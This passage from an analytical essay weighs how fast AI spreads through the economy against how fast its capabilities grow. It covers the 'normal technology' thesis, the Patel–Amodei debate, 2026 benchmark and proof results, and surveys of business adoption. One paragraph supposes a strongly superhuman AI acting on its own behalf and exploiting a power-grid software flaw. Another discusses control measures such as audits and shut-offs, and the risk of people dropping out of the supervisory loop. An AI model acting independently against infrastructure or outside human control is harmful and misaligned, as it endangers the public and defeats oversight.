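Narayanan and Kapoor expect that if AI does most tasks, people will spend more and more of their time controlling it. They compare this with the Industrial Revolution. Most jobs were once manual labour, and people in factories now mostly monitor machines, program robots and deal with breakdowns. People also have to specify what the AI should do, which can be a surprisingly large part of a project, as it can be when a company hires an outside software firm.

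Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to control AI with methods from engineering and computer security, such as audits, automatic shut-offs and giving each system access only to what it needs. They expect businesses to adopt these controls mostly out of self-interest, since badly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. They do not expect a person to approve every action, because that would either waste most of the benefit of automation or lead the person to approve actions without checking them.

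The world Narayanan and Kapoor describe could well count as deeply integrated. AI would do most of the work, and a firm whose remaining staff were mainly supervisors could not quickly return to doing it by hand. They are in effect predicting that integration will come first, over decades, with no superintelligence in the period they are willing to forecast.

Whether the supervisors stay in charge is partly a matter of choice. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a detailed analysis of the essay, concludes that the argument depends mostly on the prediction that no fast route exists to AI general and capable enough to break the pattern of earlier technologies, and on people choosing to resist the temptation to take themselves out of the loop. History provides some support for the prediction but is less helpful for judging what people will choose, because no earlier machine could have replaced its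 own supervisors.

### Clarifications and common ground

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in AI as Normal Technology that readers who had become more sympathetic to their view after being disappointed by OpenAI's GPT-5 had misunderstood it. They expect AI's effects to be slow even if AI keeps improving rapidly, so neither a weak new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about the thesis.

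They also objected to treating deployment as diffusion. ChatGPT's rapid early growth soon slowed, and it apparently took about a year to go from 100 million users to 200 million. Almost a year after OpenAI first offered models that reason at length before answering, the share of users trying them on any given day was still below 1%. They also accepted that a new AI capability can reach everyone at once, whereas people got access to the early internet gradually, as computers became cheaper and connections faster. But they thought this made diffusion only slightly faster, and that it feels much faster because people constantly have to decide whether to use the latest tool.

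In the follow-up, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI becomes able to improve itself repeatedly. They expect that if they are wrong, they will be wrong about nearly everything.

In November 2025 Kapoor and Narayanan published a joint statement in the magazine Asterisk with several people who wrote *AI 2027*. Both sides agreed that AI will remain a normal technology until the arrival of strong artificial general intelligence, roughly meaning AI that can do whatever people can. They also agreed that such AI would not be a normal technology if somebody built and deployed it in the next few years. They said that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad, and that governments should watch for one. Both sides also supported transparency rules, audits and legal protection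 for safety researchers. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan complained that the federal government had taken no concrete action on any of these three policies.

The joint statement considerably narrows the dispute. The two groups can agree about how today's AI is affecting the economy because they disagree mainly about how soon much more capable AI will arrive.

### Whether the historical comparison holds

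The most obvious difference between AI and electricity is that customers don't need new factories to use AI. Much of the delay that David described came from buildings and machinery that were too valuable to scrap. An accountancy firm can start using a new AI model the day it comes out, on the computers it already owns.

Computers are a closer comparison, and they were also slow to raise productivity. Intel sold the first commercial microprocessor in 1971, and in 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth picked up only around 1995, from about 1.5% a year to nearly 3%. By then, offices had spent years putting records into databases and reorganising work around them. Offices have already done much of this work, so AI should spread faster than computers did, though the experience of the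 1980s suggests that convenient access alone is not enough to raise productivity.

AI might also do the work of integrating itself, which dynamos and tractors could not. Second Thoughts expects people who foresee rapid change to argue that AI will adapt itself to the job, whereas earlier technologies forced firms to adapt jobs to the machine. The insurer mentioned earlier needs three years to rebuild its claims department. Suppose it spends two of those years rewriting software, sorting records and drafting procedures, and the third getting approval from managers, regulators and unions. If AI did the first kind of work ten times as fast, the rebuilding would take about 1.2 years. Even if AI did that work instantly, the rebuilding would still take a year unless the approvals also sped up.

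There was little sign of this in 2025, when AI companies were still sending human engineers to help customers. OpenAI's engineers worked with the tractor maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, on personalised pesticide advice. But AI has become much better at long software projects since then. In *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* (May 2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues criticised Google for withholding the evidence behind its claim, but accepted that teams of AI agents can work on certain kinds of tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. Rebuilding a firm's software is that sort of task, so this part of the adoption lag is probably shrinking.

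Competition could shorten the lag further. Second Thoughts notes that a few bold firms might outcompete cautious ones, as Uber did when it disregarded taxi laws. An insurer founded in 2027 could build its claims department around AI from the start, much as growing industries built electric factories while older industries kept their shafts and belts. It would still need years to obtain licences and win customers, but the industry could change without its rivals reorganising.

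### The dispute over whether slow diffusion is an excuse

Dwarkesh Patel says that AI does so little work because it lacks abilities that ordinary employees have. He calls the alternative explanation, slow diffusion, "cope", slang for a comforting excuse. He quotes the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who argues that AI that was truly like a person could fit into an economy immediately, as skilled, experienced immigrants do.

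Patel thinks an AI would fit into a firm more easily than a new employee. It could read all of the firm's messages and documents in minutes and share what it learned with its copies. Hiring is risky because employers cannot easily tell good applicants from bad ones, but a firm that had found a good AI could run more copies of it. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year in total. Patel argues that if AI could replace them, firms would be spending trillions on it, but in December 2025 AI companies' revenue was far below that.

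The comparison with immigrants is persuasive about a single job because a firm can take on a new colleague without reorganizing, as in Aschenbrenner's argument about AI remote workers. But some skilled immigrants wait years to work in their profession. A foreign doctor, however good, usually has to pass new exams and repeat training before treating patients, and an AI doctor would face at least as much suspicion.

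Even an AI that fitted in as easily as a new employee might need several years to reach deep integration, because jobs fall vacant gradually. American employers hire a little over 5 million people a month, which adds up to about 40% of all jobs in a year. Suppose AI filled every vacancy in cognitive work from the day it could do the job, and firms dismissed nobody. If all posts were equally likely to fall vacant, AI would hold 80% of these jobs after four years. At half that rate of turnover, which is more realistic for people in settled careers, it would take eight years. Firms could go faster by dismissing staff, but they would face legal obstacles, public anger and resistance from their own managers.

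In February 2026 Patel put the objection to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei replied that AI is spreading through the economy faster than any earlier technology, but not infinitely fast. He described two exponential curves, one for what AI can do and a second, following behind it, for its spread through the economy.

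His example was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It is very easy for a developer to set up, but individual developers and start-ups adopt a new feature many months before a large food company does. At the large company, the tool has to pass legal review and security checks. Leaders have to decide that it is worth perhaps $50 million and then explain it to managers two levels below, who have to introduce it to 3,000 developers. None of these delays happens because the tool is bad at programming, so a lack of ability doesn't explain all of the lag.

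Amodei cited Anthropic's revenue as evidence of fast adoption. It had grown about tenfold a year, from $100 million in 2023 to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. He expected growth to slow somewhat in 2026, and guessed that even very powerful AI would multiply revenue by perhaps three to ten a year once sales reached hundreds of billions of dollars. One company's sales are only a rough guide to adoption, since they can also grow when it takes customers from rivals or sells more to people who already use AI. Still, the figures fit his middle position better than either extreme.

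Amodei and Patel disagree less than the word "cope" suggests. Amodei agreed that AI had not yet reached the level Patel had in mind, and Patel accepted that diffusion would cause a slight slowdown. If Patel is right that AI is still short of that level, the adoption lag has barely begun, because it starts only when AI can do most cognitive work. Narayanan and Kapoor could then be right that current AI spreads slowly but wrong about how fast its successors will spread.

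Amodei's dates suggest that AI would be at least close to strongly superhuman before it did most of the economy's work. He gave about even odds that within one to three years there would be a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning a very large number of AI systems as able as Nobel Prize winners. He allowed another one or two years, or at a stretch five, for such AI to earn trillions of dollars. These systems would be well above roughly human-level AI, and a few trillion dollars is well short of what knowledge workers earn.

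Uncertainty about adoption also slows AI development. Data centres take a year or two to build, so Anthropic must decide how much computing to buy before it knows how fast sales will grow. Amodei said that if he bought computing expecting $1 trillion in revenue and only $800 billion came in, Anthropic would go bankrupt. A careful company therefore buys less computing than it would if it were sure of demand, which lengthens the capability interval somewhat.

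### What slow diffusion implies about the order

Slow diffusion limits how quickly AI changes the economy, but it does not by itself limit how capable AI becomes. An AI company can train a better model while hospitals are still testing an earlier one. The historical record is therefore compatible with either deep integration or strongly superhuman AI coming first, depending on how quickly capabilities improve.

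Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion that people will integrate AI at their own pace depends on both slow diffusion and their further claim that AI will not become superintelligent in the foreseeable future. That claim depends partly on AI having to learn from deployment, which, as the earlier dispute about practice showed, is more plausible for running a company than for AI research. They also expected AI to far outperform people, as it does in chess, at only a few real-world cognitive tasks. AI's mathematical proofs of 2026 weaken their case but do not refute it, since a computer can check a proof much as it can check a chess game. The proofs do show that the exceptions include work of great scientific value.

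According to a comment on the forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan said in an interview that he would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. By December 2026, AI agents could often finish a day's worth of skilled programming without help. Whether that meets his test depends on how general the assistant has to be and how much setup the user may do.

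Slow diffusion also protects against some dangers less than others. Kapoor wrote in May 2026 that an attacker who uses AI to cause harm does not have to wait for organisations to adopt it. A strongly superhuman AI acting on its own behalf would not have to wait either. If it found a flaw in the software that runs a power grid, it could exploit the flaw even if the electricity company had never used AI.

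The stronger the historical evidence for slow adoption, the more the answer depends on the claim about capability. If AI did 10% of cognitive work when it reached human level, and its share then grew at the speed of factory electrification, it would take 24 years to reach 80%. Even if AI took ten years to go from human level to strongly superhuman, which Eli Lifland treats as a slow case, it would become strongly superhuman 14 years before it did 80% of cognitive work.

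## Tests of what AI can do and how reliably it does it

AI's results in controlled tests varied greatly between fields in 2026. AI proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, but the best system failed more than half of the projects in a test built from ordinary freelance jobs.

### Two proofs from November 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns where a particular function equals zero. The locations of these zeros are closely connected to how the prime numbers are distributed (Yates, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, 2026).

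The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers verified the proof within a day. They confirmed that the formal statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that several independent checking programs accept the proof.

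Three days later Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about the limits of calculation. It concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. If the top row is a, b and the bottom row is c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger tables have far more products to add or subtract, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for a table with 20 rows. The determinant has a shortcut that avoids nearly all of this work, and mathematicians suspected that the permanent has none.

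Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) sets out what Anthropic's paper proves. For large n, computing the permanent of a table with n rows by addition and multiplication takes at least

2^(c(log n)^(4/3))

steps, where c is a positive constant. A polynomial such as n^k can be written as 2^(k log n), with logarithms to base 2. Since c(log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows k log n for any k, no polynomial number of steps is enough. OpenAI's proof has 5/4 in place of 4/3, a slightly weaker result, as Aaronson notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

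People contributed very different amounts to the two results. A research version of Claude found Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP, wrote the paper and translated the proof into Lean, according to *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026). The Riemann proof took months of repeated work under Alpöge's expert guidance, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). The Riemann proof is therefore better evidence of what an expert can do with AI than of what AI can do alone.

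The Riemann proof also shows how quickly ability can grow in one field. In August, Anthropic had reported that Claude could not resolve the hypothesis, though it made a related advance while trying. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

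### How often AI succeeds at hard mathematics

OpenAI's mass release of mathematical results in October 2026 gives some idea of how often AI fails, which can't be learned from famous proofs alone. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372, of which it counted 63% as fully solved. The fully solved problems are about 6% of those posed, and each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. That is more open problems than any mathematician could solve in a lifetime, but a 6% success rate would be far too low for a task like running a company's payroll.

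Fixed tests give clearer figures. Tier 4 of Epoch AI's FrontierMath consists of research-level problems with definite answers that a computer can check. The best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish between the best models, as the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

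The same model did far worse on problems that nobody had solved. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, tested five models on 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. Each model worked without human help, could spend $300 per problem, and had to write its proofs in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the problems, and the other four models solved none.

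A third test falls between these two. In October 2026 First Proof, a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems 24 hours to solve ten problems with known solutions of at most 12 pages. GPT-6 Astra solved seven for $36. ProofCouncil, an academic team's system that runs Astra with much more computing power, solved nine for $1,888. The reviewers judged that only four of Astra's ten answers cited earlier work adequately, so somebody would often have had to fix the citations even when the mathematics was right.

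### Freelance projects and office tasks

Williams suggests that AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. The Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI on similarly practical work. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, such as product animations, architectural drawings, small video games and data analysis. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200.

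The AI receives the client's brief and files. Human graders compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The best AI agent passed on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. Many failures were basic, such as corrupted files, missing parts or videos that were far too short. In November 2026 Anthropic reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

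If the score follows the logistic curve used earlier for adoption, its rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year corresponds to a speed k of a little over 3, twice that of the faster adoption curve. At that pace, it would pass 80% in roughly another six months. Two data points are weak evidence of a trend, but AI's ability to do this kind of work has clearly been growing faster than firms are likely to reorganise to use it.

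GPT-6 Astra's scores on the four tests show how uneven one model can be:

| Test | What the AI has to produce | GPT-6 Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Answers to research-level problems | 97.6% |
| First Proof | Written proofs of research results | 70% |
| Remote Labor Index | Finished freelance projects | About 21% |
| FrontierMath Erdős | Proofs that nobody has found | 3% |

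A trained person would find most of the freelance projects much easier than anything else in the table. AI probably does worse on them because no program can reliably judge whether a client would like an animation, so developers cannot train AI on this work the way they train it on mathematics.

AI does much better on OpenAI's GDPval, which covers 44 occupations, from nursing to property management. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks from their own work. Other professionals compare the AI's output with a human expert's without knowing which is which. When OpenAI launched the test in September 2025, the best model matched or beat the expert in 48% of comparisons. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached 83% in March 2026.

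Most GDPval tasks produce a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides, and the instructions supply the necessary context. Remote Labor Index projects often need several kinds of specialised software, and one broken file can ruin the whole delivery. Neither test requires the AI to question a client who doesn't know what they want, or to remember what went wrong last month. High scores on GDPval therefore show that AI can do many professional tasks, but not that it can do a professional's whole job.

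### How long a task AI can finish

To estimate an AI's time horizon, METR first times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software. It then has the AI attempt each task several times and fits a curve to the results. If t is the time a person needs and h is the 50% time horizon, the curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer.

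METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. Those two figures imply a b of about 0.58, which makes it possible to extend the curve to stricter standards:

| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | 7 minutes |
| 95% | 2 minutes |
| 99% | 7 seconds |

The last three rows go well beyond what the test can measure, and they are probably too pessimistic, because a few faulty or ambiguous tasks would be enough to flatten the curve. But the general pattern matters for employers, because an AI that can do half a day's work with a 50% chance of success may be dependable only for jobs that take a few minutes.

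Newer models have much longer horizons, and METR has had trouble finding tasks long enough to measure them. Its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, was about 14.5 hours at a 50% success rate, with a 95% interval from 6 to 98 hours. If the horizon had kept doubling every 131 days, the rate Tadepalli used, it would have reached about 70 hours by December. With the same value of b, the 80% horizon would then be about six and a half hours, close to a full working day.

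### Trials of people working with AI

Benchmarks test AI alone, but most workers use it as an assistant. The best way to measure its effect on their work is to choose randomly who may use it, or for which tasks. Zheyuan Cui, Mert Demirer and colleagues combined the results of three such experiments, which involved 4,867 programmers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Those with an early AI coding assistant completed about 26% more tasks.

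METR got the opposite result in 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in large open-source projects that they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. This is a reason to be somewhat skeptical of surveys in which workers estimate their own gains from AI.

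That study used AI from early 2025, which was far weaker than today's. METR began a larger study later that year and reported on it in February 2026. Programmers from the first study now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4% less, though both estimates were uncertain enough that the true gain could be zero.

METR considered even these results unreliable, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks from the study so they wouldn't have to do them without AI. The missing tasks were probably the ones where AI helped most, so the true gain was probably larger. The programmers' unwillingness to work without AI is also a step towards dependence on it, although it doesn't show that they were unable to.

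In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar set of software tools, half of them with AI. The AI group was not significantly faster, and it averaged 50% on a later test of understanding, compared with 67% for the others. New staff who learn this way may never acquire the skills their firm would need if it had to stop using AI.

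### From diagnosis tests to patients

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, an AI system that diagnoses illness. The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before naming a disease. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%.

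A lead this large is strong evidence that AI diagnoses written cases better than generalists do. The physicians would have done better with help from specialists, whom they would normally consult on a baffling case, but that help is very unlikely to have closed the whole gap.

Tests on simulated patients don't show how well AI would do with real ones, partly because a frightened person may not answer questions as clearly. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Andrew Bean and colleagues gave medical scenarios to 1,298 members of the public. Older AI models working alone identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, but people who consulted the same models did so in under 35%, no better than people without them. Those using the models often left out important details or failed to pick the right answer from the AI's suggestions.

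Scores on hard cases are also a poor guide to false alarms. Suppose one in 1,000 patients with a common complaint has a rare disease, and an AI detects 83% of those who have it but wrongly suspects it in 2% of the rest. Among 100,000 patients, it finds 83 of the 100 who have the disease and raises 1,998 false alarms, so only 4% of its alarms are correct. A hospital would need to measure how often the alarms are correct for its own patients, and then whether using the AI helps them recover. It would also have to settle who is liable for a missed diagnosis. These steps take years, and a higher score on the same test would do little to shorten them.

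### Average accuracy and reliability

An AI with high average accuracy may still be too unreliable to work unsupervised. Suppose two systems each process 90% of a company's invoices correctly. One fails on every invoice in a foreign currency and handles the rest perfectly, so the company can give it the rest straight away. The other fails on a random tenth, so somebody has to check every invoice, which may take almost as long as processing them by hand.

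In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Stephan Rabanser, Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and colleagues divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. A consistent AI gets the same result when it repeats a task, and a robust one can handle small changes, such as a reworded instruction. A predictable AI's confidence matches its chance of being right, and a safe AI's mistakes do limited harm.

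A study of 14 models found that reliability had improved only slightly over about 18 months, while accuracy rose much faster. This explains how AI can keep setting records while managers remain reluctant to let it work unsupervised. The strongest models of late 2026 came out after the study and may be more reliable.

The cost of mistakes determines how much reliability a firm needs. Say a payment costs $20 to process by hand and $1 with AI, and an undetected mistake costs $2,000. AI saves the firm $19 in processing on each payment, so the firm comes out ahead if the AI's error rate is less than 0.95 percentage points above its staff's. If staff get 99.5% of payments right, an AI that gets 98% right loses the firm an average of $11 a payment after mistakes, while one that gets 99% right saves it $9. A one-point improvement that would hardly show on a benchmark could therefore lead the firm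 to hand over all its payments at once.

Long jobs require even higher reliability. If a job has 50 steps and the AI gets each one right 99% of the time, without catching its own mistakes, it completes the whole job correctly only 61% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 95% of the time. AI that notices and corrects its mistakes can succeed more often than this, so improvements in checking its own work may increase delegation more than improvements in solving harder problems.

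### When the two clocks start

The comparison between the adoption lag L and the capability interval C assumed that both begin when AI reaches roughly human level. The tests show no single moment when that happens. AI is already better than nearly everyone at some kinds of mathematics, but it is still worse than a competent freelancer at most of the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

This matters because the capability interval depends mainly on AI research, and the adoption lag on ordinary jobs. Let d be the time between AI becoming good enough to automate AI research and its becoming dependable enough for most cognitive jobs. If C runs from the first of these and L from the second, integration comes first only if

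d + L < C

In the earlier case where AI does 10% of cognitive work at the start and adoption is fast, L is 2.4 years. If C is three years and there is no delay, integration comes about seven months before strongly superhuman AI. A two-year delay pushes integration back to 4.4 years, about 1.4 years after strongly superhuman AI.

The delay could also be negative, with broad automation coming before automated research, as Epoch AI argues. Research would then be among the last things AI learns to do. The tests suggest the opposite for AI research, which consists largely of mathematics, code and experiments that a computer can score. But AI's abilities vary even within this work. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scores 170 for mathematics on Epoch AI's index but 164 for software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 167.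 Choosing which experiments to run may be harder for AI than mathematics or software engineering, and none of these tests measures it.

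## Records of how far businesses and workers rely on AI

Employers decide how much work to give AI, so controlled tests of its abilities don't measure how much businesses rely on it. By late 2026 about half of American employees used AI at work at least occasionally, and about one in six used it every day. Few firms had given AI many whole tasks, and nobody had measured how many firms could no longer manage without it.

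### Firms and workers that use AI

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses whether they have recently used AI. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that 25.0% said they had in the latest survey, and 28.2% expected to be using it within six months. Among computing and publishing firms, more than 60% had recently used it.

Businesses used to overestimate how fast they would take up AI. According to the news site TechInformed (2026), in 2023 they expected the share of businesses using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by only 14%. Lately they have underestimated it, and the 25.0% share is 2.3 percentage points above what they had predicted six months earlier.

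In August 2026, 53% of employees told the polling company Gallup that they used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% every day (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Daily use was 44% in technology and 29% in finance, but between 8% and 17% in most other industries. About half of employees said their organisation had introduced AI tools, and 26% said it had explained a clear plan for them.

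The New York Fed's *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) reports why some firms don't use AI. About half of the non-users in the New York region said it did not suit their kind of work, and roughly a quarter said it was not yet good enough. More than a third worried about privacy or security. Cost was among the least common reasons, so lower prices alone would probably persuade few of these firms to use AI. Some managers may be wrong about what AI can do, but their answers suggest that some firms don't use it because of its limits, not because they are slow to adopt it.

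### Why the surveys disagree

Estimates of AI use in the United States vary widely. The Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three surveys from late 2025. In one, 18% of firms used AI. In another, 41% of workers used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, for their jobs. In the third, 78% of the workforce had an employer that used some form of AI. These figures could all be right because they measure different things.

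Measured AI use is higher when counting workers than when counting firms, mainly because most firms are small, most people work for large ones, and large firms use AI more. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of American firms but employ only 27% of workers. Firms with 250 or more make up 0.9% and employ 56%. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, calculated from Census data that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI in October 2026, compared with 21 to 24% in the size groups below 50. Combining these shares with Allen's figures suggests that firms using AI make up about 23% of firms but employ about 34% of workers. Counting workers instead of firms therefore raises the measured rate by about 11 percentage points, although actual use is the same.

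The wording of the survey question matters almost as much. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked about AI used "in producing goods or services", which an accounts department might not think applied to it. The Bureau then asked about any business function, and the share of businesses reporting AI use rose from about 10% to about 18% (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). In October 2026 it changed the question again because of an executive order, and businesses now report their use of "Super Intelligence or SI". The term covers the same ordinary tools as before, so the answers are not about superintelligence in the sense used here. The 25.0% figure is probably one of the first results under the new name, which may have confused some respondents.

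The financial software company Ramp calculates AI adoption from its business customers' spending. By that measure, more than half of businesses paid for AI in September 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). Spending records do not depend on memory or the wording of a question, but they miss free tools and AI features inside other software. Ramp's customers may also be keener on new software than the average firm.

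CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?* reports a Census Bureau survey of individuals in which about 55% of workers used AI on the job. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, surveyed 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026 and found that 45% of workers used AI for work at least once a month.

| Source | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, from Lichtenberg | Businesses that recently used AI in any function | 25% |
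| Lazer and colleagues | Workers who use AI for work at least monthly | 45% |
| Ramp, from the St. Louis Fed | Businesses that paid for AI | Over 50% |
| Gallup | Employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% |
| Census Bureau, from CBS News | Workers who use AI on the job | 55% |
| New York Fed | Service firms in one region that used AI for more than searching | 61% |
| Executives' survey, from Allen | Workers whose employer uses AI (2025) | 78% |

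None of these shares measures how much of the work AI does.

### How much of the work goes to AI

The best evidence on the depth of AI use comes from *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* by Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026). In four survey rounds between August 2025 and May 2026, they asked American workers for their exact occupation, showed them its ten most important tasks, and asked which of these they regularly did and which they used AI for. They found a pattern they call "widespread but shallow", in which AI had reached a wide range of occupations and tasks, but in most of them fewer than half of the workers used it.

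People with nearly the same job often differ in whether they use AI. AI's abilities don't easily explain this, since these workers can all buy the same models. Bick and colleagues found that clerical and administrative workers used AI less than their tasks predicted, perhaps because of privacy and compliance rules. Workers with a lot of freedom in how they do their jobs used it more than predicted. Both findings suggest that some of the shortfall in AI use comes from slow adoption, unlike the cases in which managers say AI is not good enough.

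Use within firms is also limited. In the New York Fed's survey, only 17% of workers used AI at the typical service firm that had it, and 7% at the typical manufacturer. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than two thirds regularly used AI themselves, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

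A small group of workers uses AI far more than this. Lazer and colleagues found that 9% of workers said AI saved them at least eight hours a week, and these workers accounted for more than half of all hours saved. If integration deepens first among a few heavy users, averages will not show it.

The Census Bureau's data come closest to measuring how far businesses delegate whole tasks to AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyses survey answers from about 117,000 businesses, collected between November 2025 and early 2026. The survey covered 15 business functions (Grundy and Breaux, 2026, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*). Of the firms using AI, 57% used it in three or fewer of them. The most common were sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%), while production and distribution were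 among the least common.

Most firms used AI to help people with tasks, not to replace them. The summary of *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* says 66% of users relied on AI only in this way. TechInformed's *Small businesses report AI related changes to roles and workload* specifies that this is 66% of the firms that reported some effect on tasks. Of the firms that had replaced tasks, 71% had replaced only a small number.

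These figures imply that, roughly, at most 2% of American firms had used AI to replace more than a small number of tasks. If every firm outside the 66% had replaced some tasks, then 29% of the remaining 34%, or about 10% of AI-using firms, had replaced more than a small number, and 18% of all firms used AI at the time. The estimate is inexact because only about one business in ten answered the survey. The survey also counts a corner shop and a bank equally and predates the stronger AI agents of 2026. Still, 2% is far below every share in the table.

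### What usage logs add

AI companies can see what customers ask for, so their records don't depend on people's memories. Anthropic's Economic Index sorts uses of Claude into automation, where the user hands over a task and takes back the result, and augmentation, where the user and Claude go back and forth. In the September 2025 edition, automation made up 77% of requests from customers' own software and about half of use in the chat application. The chat application's share was 45% in the January 2026 edition.

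This can be consistent with the Census data, because the log counts requests and the survey counts firms. A company whose software sends Claude a million invoices appears a million times in the log but only once in the survey. Both sets of figures would fit if a few firms delegate a great deal and most delegate almost nothing.

Bick and colleagues compared their survey with logs from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, and found that no two of the four sources agreed closely about which tasks people use AI for. All the correlations were below 0.4, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Logs are unreliable about which occupations AI is entering because the software that sorts the conversations usually has only the text, not the user's job. A lawyer revising a contract can be counted as an editor. The software labelled more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations as editing documents, a task that official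 descriptions list only for occupations employing 2.4% of workers.

Separating automation from augmentation depends less on knowing the user's job, but researchers cannot tell from a log whether somebody checked the result afterwards, or whether anyone would have done the work without AI.

### Other countries

AI adoption differs more between countries than between most American industries. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, found that 20% of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. The share was 42% in Denmark and about 5% in Romania. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) estimates that more than 50% of the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

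Deep integration could therefore come many years earlier in some places than in others. The leading economies matter most for the question of AI dominance, because AI that ran the work of a few large countries would have great influence even if most of the world still managed without it.

### Productivity and profit

If AI were doing a large share of the work, output per worker should eventually rise. In May 2026, 65% of employees in organisations with AI told Gallup it had improved their productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how their organisation works. Kemp (2026), in Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, reports that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, while most see no change in how much they collaborate.

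Lazer and colleagues' figures give a rough estimate of the expected total gain. If the 9% of workers who save the most time each save ten hours a week, their savings average 0.9 hours per worker across the whole workforce. They account for more than half of all savings, so the total is under 1.8 hours per worker, or less than 5% of a 38-hour week. Even a 4% rise in output per hour, spread over three years, would be noticeable, since American productivity normally grows by one or two percent a year.

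Peck (2026) reports in *AI's anti-change agents* that AI's effect was not clearly visible in national productivity statistics in late 2026. Workers may overestimate how much time they save, as the programmers in METR's 2025 trial did. They may also spend the saved time on something other than extra output. Or the extra output may get stuck at a slower step within the same firm. Brian Elliott, a workplace consultant, told Peck that AI has sped up writing code but not working out what to do with it.

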